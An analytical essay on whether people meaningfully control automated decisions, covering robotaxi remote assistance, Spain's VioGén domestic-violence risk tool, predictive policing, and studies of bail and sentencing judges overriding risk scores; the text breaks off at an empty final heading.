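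On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights in much of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that they could go. The company said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but that a sudden rise in requests caused a backlog and the delays added to the congestion.

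During a power cut, many autonomous cars may need remote help at once, but a control room has the same few operators however many cars need them. Ordinary cars do not have this problem because each has its own driver. Even if each car seldom needs help, a control room staffed for average demand can have too few operators when many cars need help for the same reason. Similarly, a hand-over designed for the average driver can give slower drivers too little time.

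CTV News cites an International Energy Agency report that private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, and a forecast of between 700,000 and three million by 2035. At the ratio in the example, 8,000 cars need 120 people on duty at any time and three million need 45,000. Companies will want to manage with far fewer people, so the software will have to resolve more situations without them. Regulators should ask how long cars wait for help on the worst day of the year as well as on a normal one.

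### An override that fits the time available

It makes sense to require different kinds of override at each level.

| Level | What a person can realistically do | What the car must do without a person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct a visible error that develops over several seconds | Check that the driver is watching, brake in an emergency, and stop if the driver stays disengaged |
| 3 | Take over after a warning of ten seconds or more | Handle emergencies, keep driving during the warning, and stop if nobody responds |
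| 4 | Answer questions, approve a restart, or move a stuck car slowly | Recognise when it cannot continue and stop, even without a connection |

Level 2 comes closest to the traditional idea of a driver in control, but it is also where the human safeguard is least reliable. A driver whose attention has drifted will probably not correct an error that occurs suddenly and without warning. Regulators cannot close this gap by telling drivers that they are responsible, since the Delft participants readily accepted responsibility but gained no extra time to react. Limiting how fast the car's errors can develop would help more.

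From level 3 upwards, the car's ability to stop by itself matters more than the driver's ability to take over. An automatic stop does not depend on how quickly a driver reacts or how busy a control room is, so manufacturers can test it in advance. The driver or remote operator then decides how the journey continues, rather than having to prevent a crash.

Stopping is not always safe, though. Regulation 157 requires the system to choose the lowest-risk place it can reach, but a car that cannot change lanes by itself will stop in its current lane, even if that is the fast lane of a motorway. In San Francisco, waiting cars added to the congestion. Stopping protects the people in the car when the system can no longer handle the situation, but it can shift some of the danger to the traffic behind. An approval authority should therefore examine where cars stop, and for how long, as carefully as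 whether they stop.

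## Do officers check predictions or follow them?

Police officers rarely face the two-second deadline that is too short for a driver, and they are usually free to disagree with a risk score. This freedom gives them control only if they use it and correct more errors than they add.

### VioGén

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. By January 2025 they had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women, according to the Interior Ministry's current protocol, *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025).

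The officer who handles the complaint fills in a form about the violence, the man, the woman and any children in her care, and marks each risk indicator as present, absent or unknown. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) gives death threats and drug use by the man as examples. The woman never fills in the form, and the officer should try to check her account against witnesses, relatives and documents. The software then combines the answers into a risk level. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), a psychologist who has worked on VioGén since its early stages calls the algorithm simple and says it gives more weight to indicators linked to repeat violence. He would not disclose the exact formula.

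The level determines how much protection the woman gets. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers discreetly check on women with the lowest scores from time to time. For women with the highest scores, they provide an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard the woman's house. Prosecutors and judges also receive the score.

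An officer who disagrees with the software may raise the level but not lower it. The protocol allows an increase when the officer has noticed signs of danger that the form does not cover. The level can fall only if an officer later fills in a follow-up form and the software calculates a lower one.

Officers seldom use even this limited power. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic level in 95 per cent of cases. Officials gave about the same figure in *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report carried by The Star, though they may have been repeating the old one. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes that the decision is being left to an algorithm.

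The figure alone cannot support that conclusion. Officers already use judgement when they fill in the form, for example in deciding whether a remark counts as a death threat. They also cannot lower a level they think is too high, so the 95 per cent may include many who disagreed. The figure does show that officers either rarely thought a woman was in more danger than the software calculated or rarely acted on that thought.

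### The deaths and the new protocol

Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, The New York Times found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Among all women rated at negligible risk, about 8 per cent have reported further harm, as have about 14 per cent of those rated at low risk.

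A low score did not mean that a woman was safe. But the killings do not prove that the software ranks women badly, because many more women may have low scores than high ones. Suppose, with invented totals, that the 98 killings happened among 100,000 women, of whom 80,000 had one of the two lowest ratings. The death rate would be about 7 per 10,000 among women with low ratings and about 22 per 10,000 among the rest. The software would have identified a group at three times the risk, but more than half of the women who died would still have received the least protection.

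Outsiders have had little chance to find out how often the ratings are wrong. Eticas (2024), a non-profit that audits algorithms, says it offered the ministry a free and confidential internal audit, which never took place. In 2021 it began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence. Of the women they interviewed, 80 per cent reported problems with VioGén and only 35 per cent knew their score. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGen System* claims that severe flaws make the system underestimate women's risk. Interviews can show how the police treated women, but Eticas would have needed the ministry's data to measure how often low ratings were wrong.

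In January 2025 the government announced a major overhaul after questions about the system's effectiveness, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The new software, VioGén-2, had been running since October 2024. The protocol for using it came into force on 1 July 2025, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025).

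The protocol removes the lowest level, "no appreciable risk", partly because some women who received it were later attacked, some seriously. The remaining levels are low, medium, high and extreme. Removing the level does not by itself make any woman safer, but officers no longer see a rating that implies there is nothing to worry about. Police must reassess active cases within 72 hours at the extreme level, seven days at high and 30 days at medium. At low, they have 60 days if a court order is in force and 90 if not. Officers can redo the first form for up to 72 hours to replace "unknown" answers. They must tell the woman her level and the main reasons for it.

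VioGén's software does not learn from new cases or adjust its own cut-offs, so officers can expect the same answers to produce the same risk level next month. It also means that people have to correct the software. When a man kills or tries to kill a woman, a specialist unit must now add a report on the case to the system. The people who run VioGén can use these reports to study its worst failures, though the officer who accepted the original rating may never see the report.

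The rule that officers may only raise a level has survived the overhaul.

### An experiment with 124 Dutch officers

VioGén's records show how often officers changed a score but not why. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested one explanation, that officers trust a system when it agrees with them. About 400 Dutch officers received an online survey in 2021, and 124 completed at least one of its three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing), giving 294 responses.

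In each scenario, officers had to help seal off the area around the crime. A mock system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted escape routes and recommended one of two places to go. The researchers had learned from interviews which place officers would expect. For example, officers said that cash machine robbers nearly always escape in fast cars by motorway, so they would expect a position near the motorway. The researchers randomly varied whether the system recommended the expected place or the other one, and whether it added a short explanation.

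Officers' trust averaged about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the advice matched their judgement and 4.9 when it did not. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it. Explanations made no statistically significant difference to trust, although a larger study might have detected a small effect.

Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers do not blindly trust AI and are more prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. The direction of the result supports this conclusion, but the effect is small. Officers rated even unwelcome advice well above the midpoint of the scale, so it goes too far to say that they trust only what confirms their views. Neither place was the right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether officers would have done better to follow the system. It also tested a new tool in a single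 session, whereas automation bias, as Selten and colleagues acknowledge, mainly occurs where people have long used highly reliable systems.

### Deferring, rejecting and agreeing selectively

Officers may follow a tool too readily, reject it too readily, or agree with it selectively, accepting its errors only when they match what the officers already expect. Selective agreement is the hardest to detect because the officer still corrects some errors.

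Suppose a tool rates the risk posed by 100 men and gets 20 wrong. It overestimates the risk for ten men from a district that the officer considers rough and underestimates it for ten men from elsewhere. The officer accepts every high score from that district because it fits expectations, but checks the other files carefully and corrects all ten errors in them. This halves the number of errors without any needless overrides, which would impress an inspector, but the ten remaining errors all overestimate the risk for men from the same district.

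In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed other public officials who use algorithmic tools in their work. The interviews suggest that most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few simply deferred to it. Interviews may miss some deference, however, since people who defer may not notice or admit it.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* avoids this problem by using transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. When a score contradicted their decision, they rarely changed the decision and said that the algorithm relied too much on past records or did not know the context. These criticisms may well be correct. But if caseworkers raise them only when they disagree with a score, the criticisms do not protect families whose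 scores are wrong but match what the caseworker expected.

### When officers ignore the map

Patrol maps give officers more opportunity to ignore a forecast, because they can drive past a flagged square without signing anything. Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin, in *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), found that people in an American police department and in criminal courts resisted predictive tools by dragging their feet and obscuring data about their own work. Ajay Sandhu and Peter Fussey interviewed British officers for *The 'uberization of policing'?* (2021) and found that many were sceptical because they knew about errors and biases in the input data, and some were reluctant to use the software at all.

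This makes it difficult to find out whether the maps work. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood) studied forecasts of property crime in Shreveport, Louisiana. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) reports that the forecasts did not reduce crime compared with ordinary hot-spot maps. The idea may have been wrong, the trial may have been too small to detect a benefit, or some units may not have carried out the programme as planned.

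An officer who ignores a predictive map avoids automation bias but does not necessarily exercise meaningful control. Her knowledge improves the patrol if she skips a square because residents have told her that the burglar moved away, but she may do no better than the map if she skips it because she dislikes taking instructions from software. Her supervisors can tell which happened only if she records her reason.

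### Durham's custody tool

Durham Constabulary's officers frequently followed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which the force had trained on its own records from 2008 to 2012. ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements* reported that in an early trial HART's low-risk predictions were right 98 per cent of the time and its high-risk predictions 88 per cent.

Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, describes a later, less favourable evaluation of HART, a preliminary study of people who entered custody between September 2016 and October 2017. Custody officers and HART each rated them as low, medium or high risk, and two years later researchers checked who had returned to custody. HART was right in 53.8 per cent of cases and the officers in 52.2 per cent, a difference of about 16 correct ratings per 1,000 people.

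HART's advantage was larger at the extremes. Its low-risk ratings proved correct 78.8 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for the officers' ratings. It also gave a high-risk rating to 89.8 per cent of the people who returned for a serious offence, while officers gave one to 81.2 per cent. A tool can improve this last figure by rating more people high-risk, and Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* lists deliberate over-estimation of risk among HART's flaws.

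These results compare officers with software. They do not show whether officers who saw HART's rating made better decisions than officers who did not. A force that keeps a person in charge needs to know this. Geoffrey Barnes, who led the study, thought the forecasts should support and challenge officers but never replace them.

Durham stopped using HART in September 2020, according to Thompson, because continuing to refine the model and meet legal and ethical requirements took too many resources. Fair Trials, which campaigns against such tools, obtained records of more than 12,000 people assessed between 2016 and 2021. The force's reason for stopping suggests that supervising a tool properly can take more resources than a small gain in accuracy justifies.

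### Chicago's list

Chicago's Strategic Subject List began in 2013 as a pilot with 426 people. The police department's central command sent the names to district commanders and left them to decide what to do. Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide. But they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, possibly because officers used the list to find suspects for past shootings.

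If so, officers treated a forecast as evidence. A detective with an unsolved shooting can easily start with a list of "high-risk" men nearby, and every arrest of someone on the list makes it look more accurate. In *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime* (2016), mathbabe complains that the police arrested scores of people on their lists and then cited the share of arrested people who were on the lists as proof of accuracy.

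According to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), 399,412 people had a score by July 2018. The department scored everyone police had arrested at least once in the four years before it calculated the scores. The model was meant to predict victims as well as offenders, but a shooting victim with no arrest had no score, while a person arrested for a non-violent misdemeanour could have one. The model also treated an arrest as proof of guilt, even if a court later acquitted the person.

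The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so someone who left a gang in 2016 could have kept the same score for more than two years. Two commanders told the inspector general that they knew of no formal training. One of them estimated that about 95 per cent of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the department's own data listed only 16.3 per cent as confirmed gang members. An officer who believed that estimate would treat a score as a sign of gang involvement.

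The department as a whole could not claim to be in control either. Nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5 of the model, and the police were already using version 5 by the time RAND published its study of version 1. The Illinois Institute of Technology calculated the scores, and the department had still not received the algorithm when it decided to end the programme. It closed the programme on 1 November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the models.

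### Why errors stay hidden

Officers seldom find out that a prediction was wrong. Acting on a forecast can hide its error, as with the flagged square where no burglary happens. Errors are also hard to notice when the predicted event is rare. Saunders and colleagues point out that a person at "very high risk" of homicide might have a 1 per cent chance of it in a year. An officer responsible for 20 such people would expect one death in five years. If the true risk were half that, the officer would expect one in ten years, and could spend a whole career without noticing the difference.

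Police records can also seem to confirm a wrong forecast. In a hypothetical example, two districts, North and South, each have 100 offences a month. Police send 60 per cent of patrols to North and 40 per cent to South. They record only the offences that patrols come across, 60 in North and 40 in South. Software that divides patrols according to these records recommends the same split again. The chief concludes that the software works because the records match the forecast. If the first split had been 80 to 20, police would have recorded 80 offences in North and 20 in South, and the forecast would have looked just as accurate.

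The result changes if victims report some offences themselves and patrols find only part of the rest:

| Where the records come from | North | South | Next split of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols only | 60 | 40 | 60 to 40 |
| Victims report 50 offences in each district; patrols find some of the others | 50 + 30 = 80 | 50 + 20 = 70 | 53 to 47 |
| Victims report 50 in North but only 30 in South; patrols find some of the others | 50 + 30 = 80 | 30 + 28 = 58 | 58 to 42 |

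If the police repeat the process every month, equal reporting brings the split back towards 50 to 50. With unequal reporting it settles at about 56 to 44, even though the districts have the same amount of crime.

Two modelling papers made this problem well known. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published patrol algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. It would have sent officers mainly to areas where police had already recorded many drug offences, although survey data suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues used a simplified mathematical model to show that if one district has only slightly more crime than another, software that learns from the crime patrols discover can eventually send nearly every patrol there.

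Critics of these papers object that commercial patrol software mostly predicted burglaries and car crime, which victims often report, rather than drug offences. The second row of the table supports this objection and the third shows its limits. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), a field test by Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler, found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between days when Los Angeles police used the software and days when they used analysts' maps. This is evidence that the software did not make bias worse, but the analysts' maps may have had the same bias.

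Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the records for how often police were present. In the first row, dividing 60 offences by 60 per cent of patrols and 40 offences by 40 per cent gives a total of 100 in both cases. The correction requires the force to know where its officers went. It may not know this if they ignore the map or obscure their movements.

### What police use in 2026

VioGén is still expanding. The Ministerio del Interior's October 2025 bulletin, *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025), describes it as covering all of Spain. The region of Andalusia is connecting its own units to VioGén-2 under an agreement published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 3 de junio de 2025, de la Secretaría General Técnica* (2025). The AI Act's ban on predicting crime from profiles alone probably does not affect VioGén, because an assessment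 starts with a reported offence.

The Basque Country has a separate tool, EPV-R. It leaves a lot of room for officers' personal opinions, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*. An officer who expects a man from another culture to be violent could enter that opinion as an answer and receive a score that appears to confirm it.

In Britain, Amnesty International's *Automated Racism* (2025) counted 32 police forces that had used place-based prediction and 11 that had used person-based prediction. West Midlands Police have a four-weekly knife crime forecast. In August 2025 the government announced that it wanted an interactive map of England and Wales by 2030 that would use AI to predict where crime is likely. The map would make the feedback between patrols and crime records a national problem unless its designers include data that do not depend on where the police patrol.

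### The police case, and three requirements

Police have good reasons to want these tools. No force can guard every woman who reports violence or patrol every street, so officers must set priorities with or without software. Barnes argues that HART drew on more than 100,000 custody events, which would take an officer decades to experience, and applied the same rules to everyone. Officers' hunches can be just as biased as arrest records, and are harder to inspect. Saunders and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which patrol software predicted crime better than analysts did and patrols guided by it reduced crime, though the software's developers helped write the study.

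These arguments support using forecasts to decide where to look or whom to protect, but they are much weaker as reasons to stop or arrest anyone. To stop or arrest someone, an officer needs independent grounds, meaning facts that would justify the action if the score did not exist. Under this rule, an officer could arrest a man for a shooting because a witness saw him fire, but not because of his place on Chicago's list. Some correct forecasts will go unused. However, the officer will have something to check the score against, and it will be harder to treat an arrest as proof of the forecast that led to it.

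Forces also need outcome data that does not depend on where they patrolled, such as hospital records of stab wounds and surveys of crime victims. A force could also assign a small share of patrols at random and compare what they find with the map's predictions. For VioGén, homicide reports alone cannot show how often a low rating was right. Researchers could contact a random sample of women a few months after they received low ratings, provided they could do so safely, and ask whether the violence had continued.

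Finally, someone must be able to lower a score as well as raise it. Spain's upward-only rule has a sensible purpose, because an overworked officer might otherwise downgrade a woman to save time, and she could die. But the rule doesn't provide more officers to protect the women whose scores are raised. Suppose a unit can closely protect 50 women, the software gives 40 the highest level, and officers raise 30 more to that level for good reasons. Twenty women will then get less protection than their level requires, and someone will decide informally which twenty. It would be safer to let two officers lower a score if they agree and record their reasons, so that others can review the decision.

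The power to lower a score matters even more when police use the score against the person it describes. A false arrest record or an old gang label can lead police to visit and stop someone repeatedly. An officer who knows the entry is wrong should be able to correct the score for all her colleagues. If she can only ignore it herself, the next officer will see the same wrong score.

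## Do judges improve on the scores they override?

A bail judge can depart from a risk score in either direction, whereas a Spanish officer using VioGén can only raise the risk level. The judge also tends to know things about the defendant that the score leaves out. If people can improve on software by overriding it, they are likely to do so in court. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have measured improvement in different ways.

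### A trial in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely known American bail tool. It uses the defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to rate the risk of missing court and the risk of committing a new crime, each on a scale from 1 to 6. It also flags a high risk of violent crime. A formula combines these ratings with local policy to recommend how the judge should release the defendant.

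Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, report what they believe is the first randomised trial of how such scores affect real judges' decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge chose mainly between a signature bond, where the defendant promises to return to court and pays nothing, and cash bail, where the defendant must deposit money to be released. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the analysis covers 1,891 people from its first year.

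In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed the same cases. By their counts, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases with a printout and 69.9 per cent of cases without one, when the judge had not seen the recommendation. The printout therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. An inspector who looked only at the 75.5 per cent would greatly overestimate the tool's influence.

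Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error to find out whether the printout improved decisions. One is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime. The other is cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble without it, which nobody can observe directly. But because the printout was assigned at random, the cases with and without it should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Suppose that, per 1,000 cases, a judge with the printout gives signature bonds to 20 more of these people than a judge without it. Then 20 fewer of them must have received cash bail unnecessarily, even though nobody knows the total.

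| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 705 | 705 |
| Missed court after a signature bond | 218 | 221 |
| New crime after a signature bond | 211 | 202 |
| New violent crime after a signature bond | 36 | 44 |

The printout made no statistically significant difference to either kind of error. Imai and colleagues found hints that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, but they found no substantial effect on racial differences. These are interim data, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results to illustrate their method rather than as the trial's final findings.

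Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the court had always followed the PSA. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25 per cent. Following every recommendation would have meant more needless cash bail. Whether that is worse overall depends on how harmful needless cash bail is compared with a mistaken signature bond, so they varied the ratio from a hundredth to a hundred. The evidence did not favour the PSA over the judge at any ratio in this range. For missed court dates, it favoured the judge when needless cash bail was counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken signature bond. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 times.

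In Dane County, then, the judge did better than the score, but seeing the score did not improve the judge's decisions. One likely reason is that the judge already had useful information. A police officer's sworn account described the arrest, and the defence lawyer sometimes explained how long the defendant had lived in the area and whether they had a job or family there.

However, part of the PSA's disadvantage may come from the county's policy rather than from poor predictions. If officials had raised the cut-off so that the tool recommended cash bail in only 25 per cent of cases, it would have made fewer needless recommendations. It is unclear whether the judge would still have done better.

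### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) removes this difficulty by comparing each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. It covers 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The law there allows bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, so accuracy is a fair test of their decisions.

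The city's algorithm recommended detention in about 16 per cent of cases. In 54 per cent of these, the defendant went free anyway. Of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, 12 per cent stayed in jail, some because they could not pay the bail the judge had set. That is about 86 overrides towards release and 100 towards detention per 1,000 cases.

Suppose a judge releases 80 per cent of defendants. To evaluate her overrides, researchers need to know how many people would have misbehaved if the court had instead released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. Judges jailed some of those people, but, as in the New York bail study, the roughly random assignment of cases helps researchers estimate how they would have behaved if released.

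In an invented example, some judges release 90 per cent of this low-scoring group, and 13 per cent of the people they release misbehave. More lenient judges release 95 per cent, and 13.5 per cent misbehave. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 14 per cent, the algorithm's rate. If 17 per cent of the people our first judge releases misbehave, her overrides have raised the rate by three percentage points; if 12 per cent do, her overrides have lowered it by two.

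Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides no better than random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. At the city's release rate of 83 per cent, this comes to roughly 750 more cases of misconduct over the period.

The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They were no more experienced than their colleagues and had similar politics, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

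The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used. They differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave much more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding whether to impose money bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

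Court records support this. The weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little, and too little to aggravating factors that pretrial staff had reported, such as a threat to a witness. They imposed money bail more often than the better judges and required treatment or counselling less often. They also overreacted to alarming cases. After hearing about another defendant's arrest for serious violence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct.

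These explanations are less certain than the main result, which depends on extending the line correctly. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with other ways of drawing it. The results also held when the researchers counted only missed court dates, so the findings do not depend on where police make arrests.

However, the study is a poor test of what judges can do when they have time to think. The city's judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and typically lasted less than five minutes. They rarely asked questions, and the prosecutor almost never attended. The Dane County judge could hear from lawyers, which may help explain the better result there, but Dane County may also have had a better judge.

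### Young defendants in Virginia

At sentencing, a judge may have good reasons to depart from a score even if it predicts reoffending perfectly. In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using a risk assessment tool to recommend alternatives to prison for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just on either side of the tool's cut-off. Those who narrowly qualified for the lenient recommendation were six percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people who qualified.

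Total imprisonment did not change. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. If the scores had helped judges identify the people most likely to reoffend, reoffending should have fallen, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did.

Young defendants benefited most clearly when judges departed from the risk scores. Youth raises a risk score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac estimated how the tool changed outcomes for young defendants relative to older ones, and what would have happened if judges had always followed it.

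| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | As judges used the tool | If judges had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of prison or jail | 4 percentage points higher | 15 percentage points higher |
| Sentence length | 12% longer | 53% longer |

A judge who gives a 19-year-old a second chance may agree entirely with the score about the risk, but an evaluation that counted only reoffending would record much of this leniency as error. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also interpret the systematic departures from the scores as a sign that judges had other aims.

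Judges were also more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. The tool had no detectable effect on racial disparities across the state, but disparities grew in the courts where it had the most influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that having a job or being married also made leniency more likely. Unlike race, having a job is a defensible reason for leniency, because prison would end it.

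The scores seemed to influence judges less over the years, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges did not find them useful. If judges had gradually come to defer to the scores, one would expect that influence to have grown.

### Volunteers with a score

Laboratory studies are more encouraging about people's ability to use a score. In an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw an algorithm's estimate predicted reoffending more accurately than people who did not, but did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. In an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, advice led people to change their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that untrained people predicted reoffending relatively well even without a score.

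Dyevre and Shahvaroughi attribute that last result largely to the design of the experiment. Participants learned after every prediction whether it was right, so they could adjust the next one. People did considerably worse in later experiments without this quick feedback, which judges don't get either.

Laboratory tasks are also much simpler than a judge's work. Most participants are lay people recruited online and paid for accurate predictions. They read a few facts, all relevant to the risk. A judge has to find those facts among police reports, victims' statements and lawyers' arguments, and may notice a defendant's manner, which can mislead. Besides predicting the risk, as participants do, a judge has to decide how much of it to accept and may face public anger if the decision turns out badly. The score probably also adds less to an experienced judge's knowledge than to a participant's.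 The experiments therefore support giving people relevant facts and quick feedback, but they do not show that judges improve when they see a score.

Studies comparing courts before and after they introduced a tool also report more favourable results than the Dane County trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 such studies by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, which found that the tools were associated with lower odds of both imprisonment and reoffending. The odds ratio for imprisonment was 0.63, which would lower a rate of 40 per cent to about 30 per cent. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. For example, a county may change its bail rules in the same year it adopts a risk tool, and a before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate the effects of the two changes.

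### Is the danger deference or inconsistency?

Automation bias does not seem to be the main problem in the courts researchers have studied. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence that judges rely too much on scores, citing frequent overrides and the score's declining influence in Virginia. Most of this research comes from the United States and covers only a few fairly simple tools.

Kentucky is a partial exception. Before June 2011, its judges saw a risk score but no recommendation (Plausibly Exogenous, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023). After that, they also received recommendations, but only when the score was below a cut-off. The economist Alex Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. McKay stresses in *Who decides?* (2025) that the predictions themselves had not changed.

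The judges in Kentucky therefore changed their decisions without learning anything new about a defendant's risk. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime. A recommendation can thus influence judges by shifting the blame, which need not be automation bias. This political cover may partly offset judges' incentive to detain too many people.

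Fear of blame can also push judges to follow the algorithm rather than override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so public scrutiny did not make them better at using the algorithm.

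Inconsistency is easier to show. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and pending cases. After they set aside cases that no good tree could explain, the trees matched at least 85 per cent of decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates.

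That figure is less impressive given that magistrates refused release without cash bail in 82.5 per cent of all cases, so a rule that always refused would also match most decisions. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, the same magistrate decided them the same way 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. One pair disagreed in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

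Manchanda and colleagues did not study what happens when these magistrates override a score, but their results help explain why a shared score may not make a court more consistent. For example, if one judge overrides the score whenever a defendant is young and another whenever a defendant lives out of state, the first might release a young local defendant with a high score while the second would jail the same person.

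In these courts, inconsistent overriding therefore seems more dangerous than blind deference to the scores. Requiring more overrides would not help, since most judges in the city Angelova and colleagues studied would have made fewer errors by overriding less. Banning overrides would not help either, since it would also have stopped the better judges there from overriding and exposed young people in Virginia to much longer sentences.

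### Summaries and drafts

Software that summarizes case files may make it harder for judges to catch errors. Judges can check a score against the case file, but if they read only a summary of the file, they lose that independent source. If the summary omits that the defendant was in hospital on the day of the missed hearing, the judge has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Ben-Michael and colleagues tested generative AI as a substitute for a score. They gave Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, the same facts that the PSA uses and had it choose between a signature bond and cash bail and explain its choice. Like the PSA, it was harsher than the judge and would have imposed needless cash bail more often. It also made more errors overall.

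The result is weak evidence about the much more capable models of 2026. The researchers also gave Llama 3 only the PSA's short list of facts, so they did not test what a language model might add. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that language models could in theory use documents like clinical reports, which ordinary risk tools cannot read. That could give a court some of the information the better judges now find themselves, but someone would have to check that the model had read the reports correctly.

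In guidance first issued in December 2023, the judiciary of England and Wales tells judges that they are personally responsible for material produced in their name. It accepts that they can use AI to summarise long texts if they take care that the summary is accurate, but recommends against using it for legal research or analysis. This makes clear who must answer for a ruling but does not ensure that the judge notices an error, since a person can sign a fluent draft in good faith without knowing what it left out.

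A court could test drafting tools the way Dane County tested the PSA. Staff would prepare a summary or draft for every case but give it to the judge only when the case number was even. Researchers could compare the outcomes, the reasons in the rulings and the rate of successful appeals. They could also have independent lawyers read a sample of files in full and list the facts that mattered, to see whether judges with a summary missed more of them.

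Until a court has such results, it would be sensible for judges to read the original documents on any disputed point and form a provisional view before opening a draft. This takes time, so the tool will save less time than its seller promises. But without doing this reading first, a judge has little basis for rejecting the draft.

### What a good override needs

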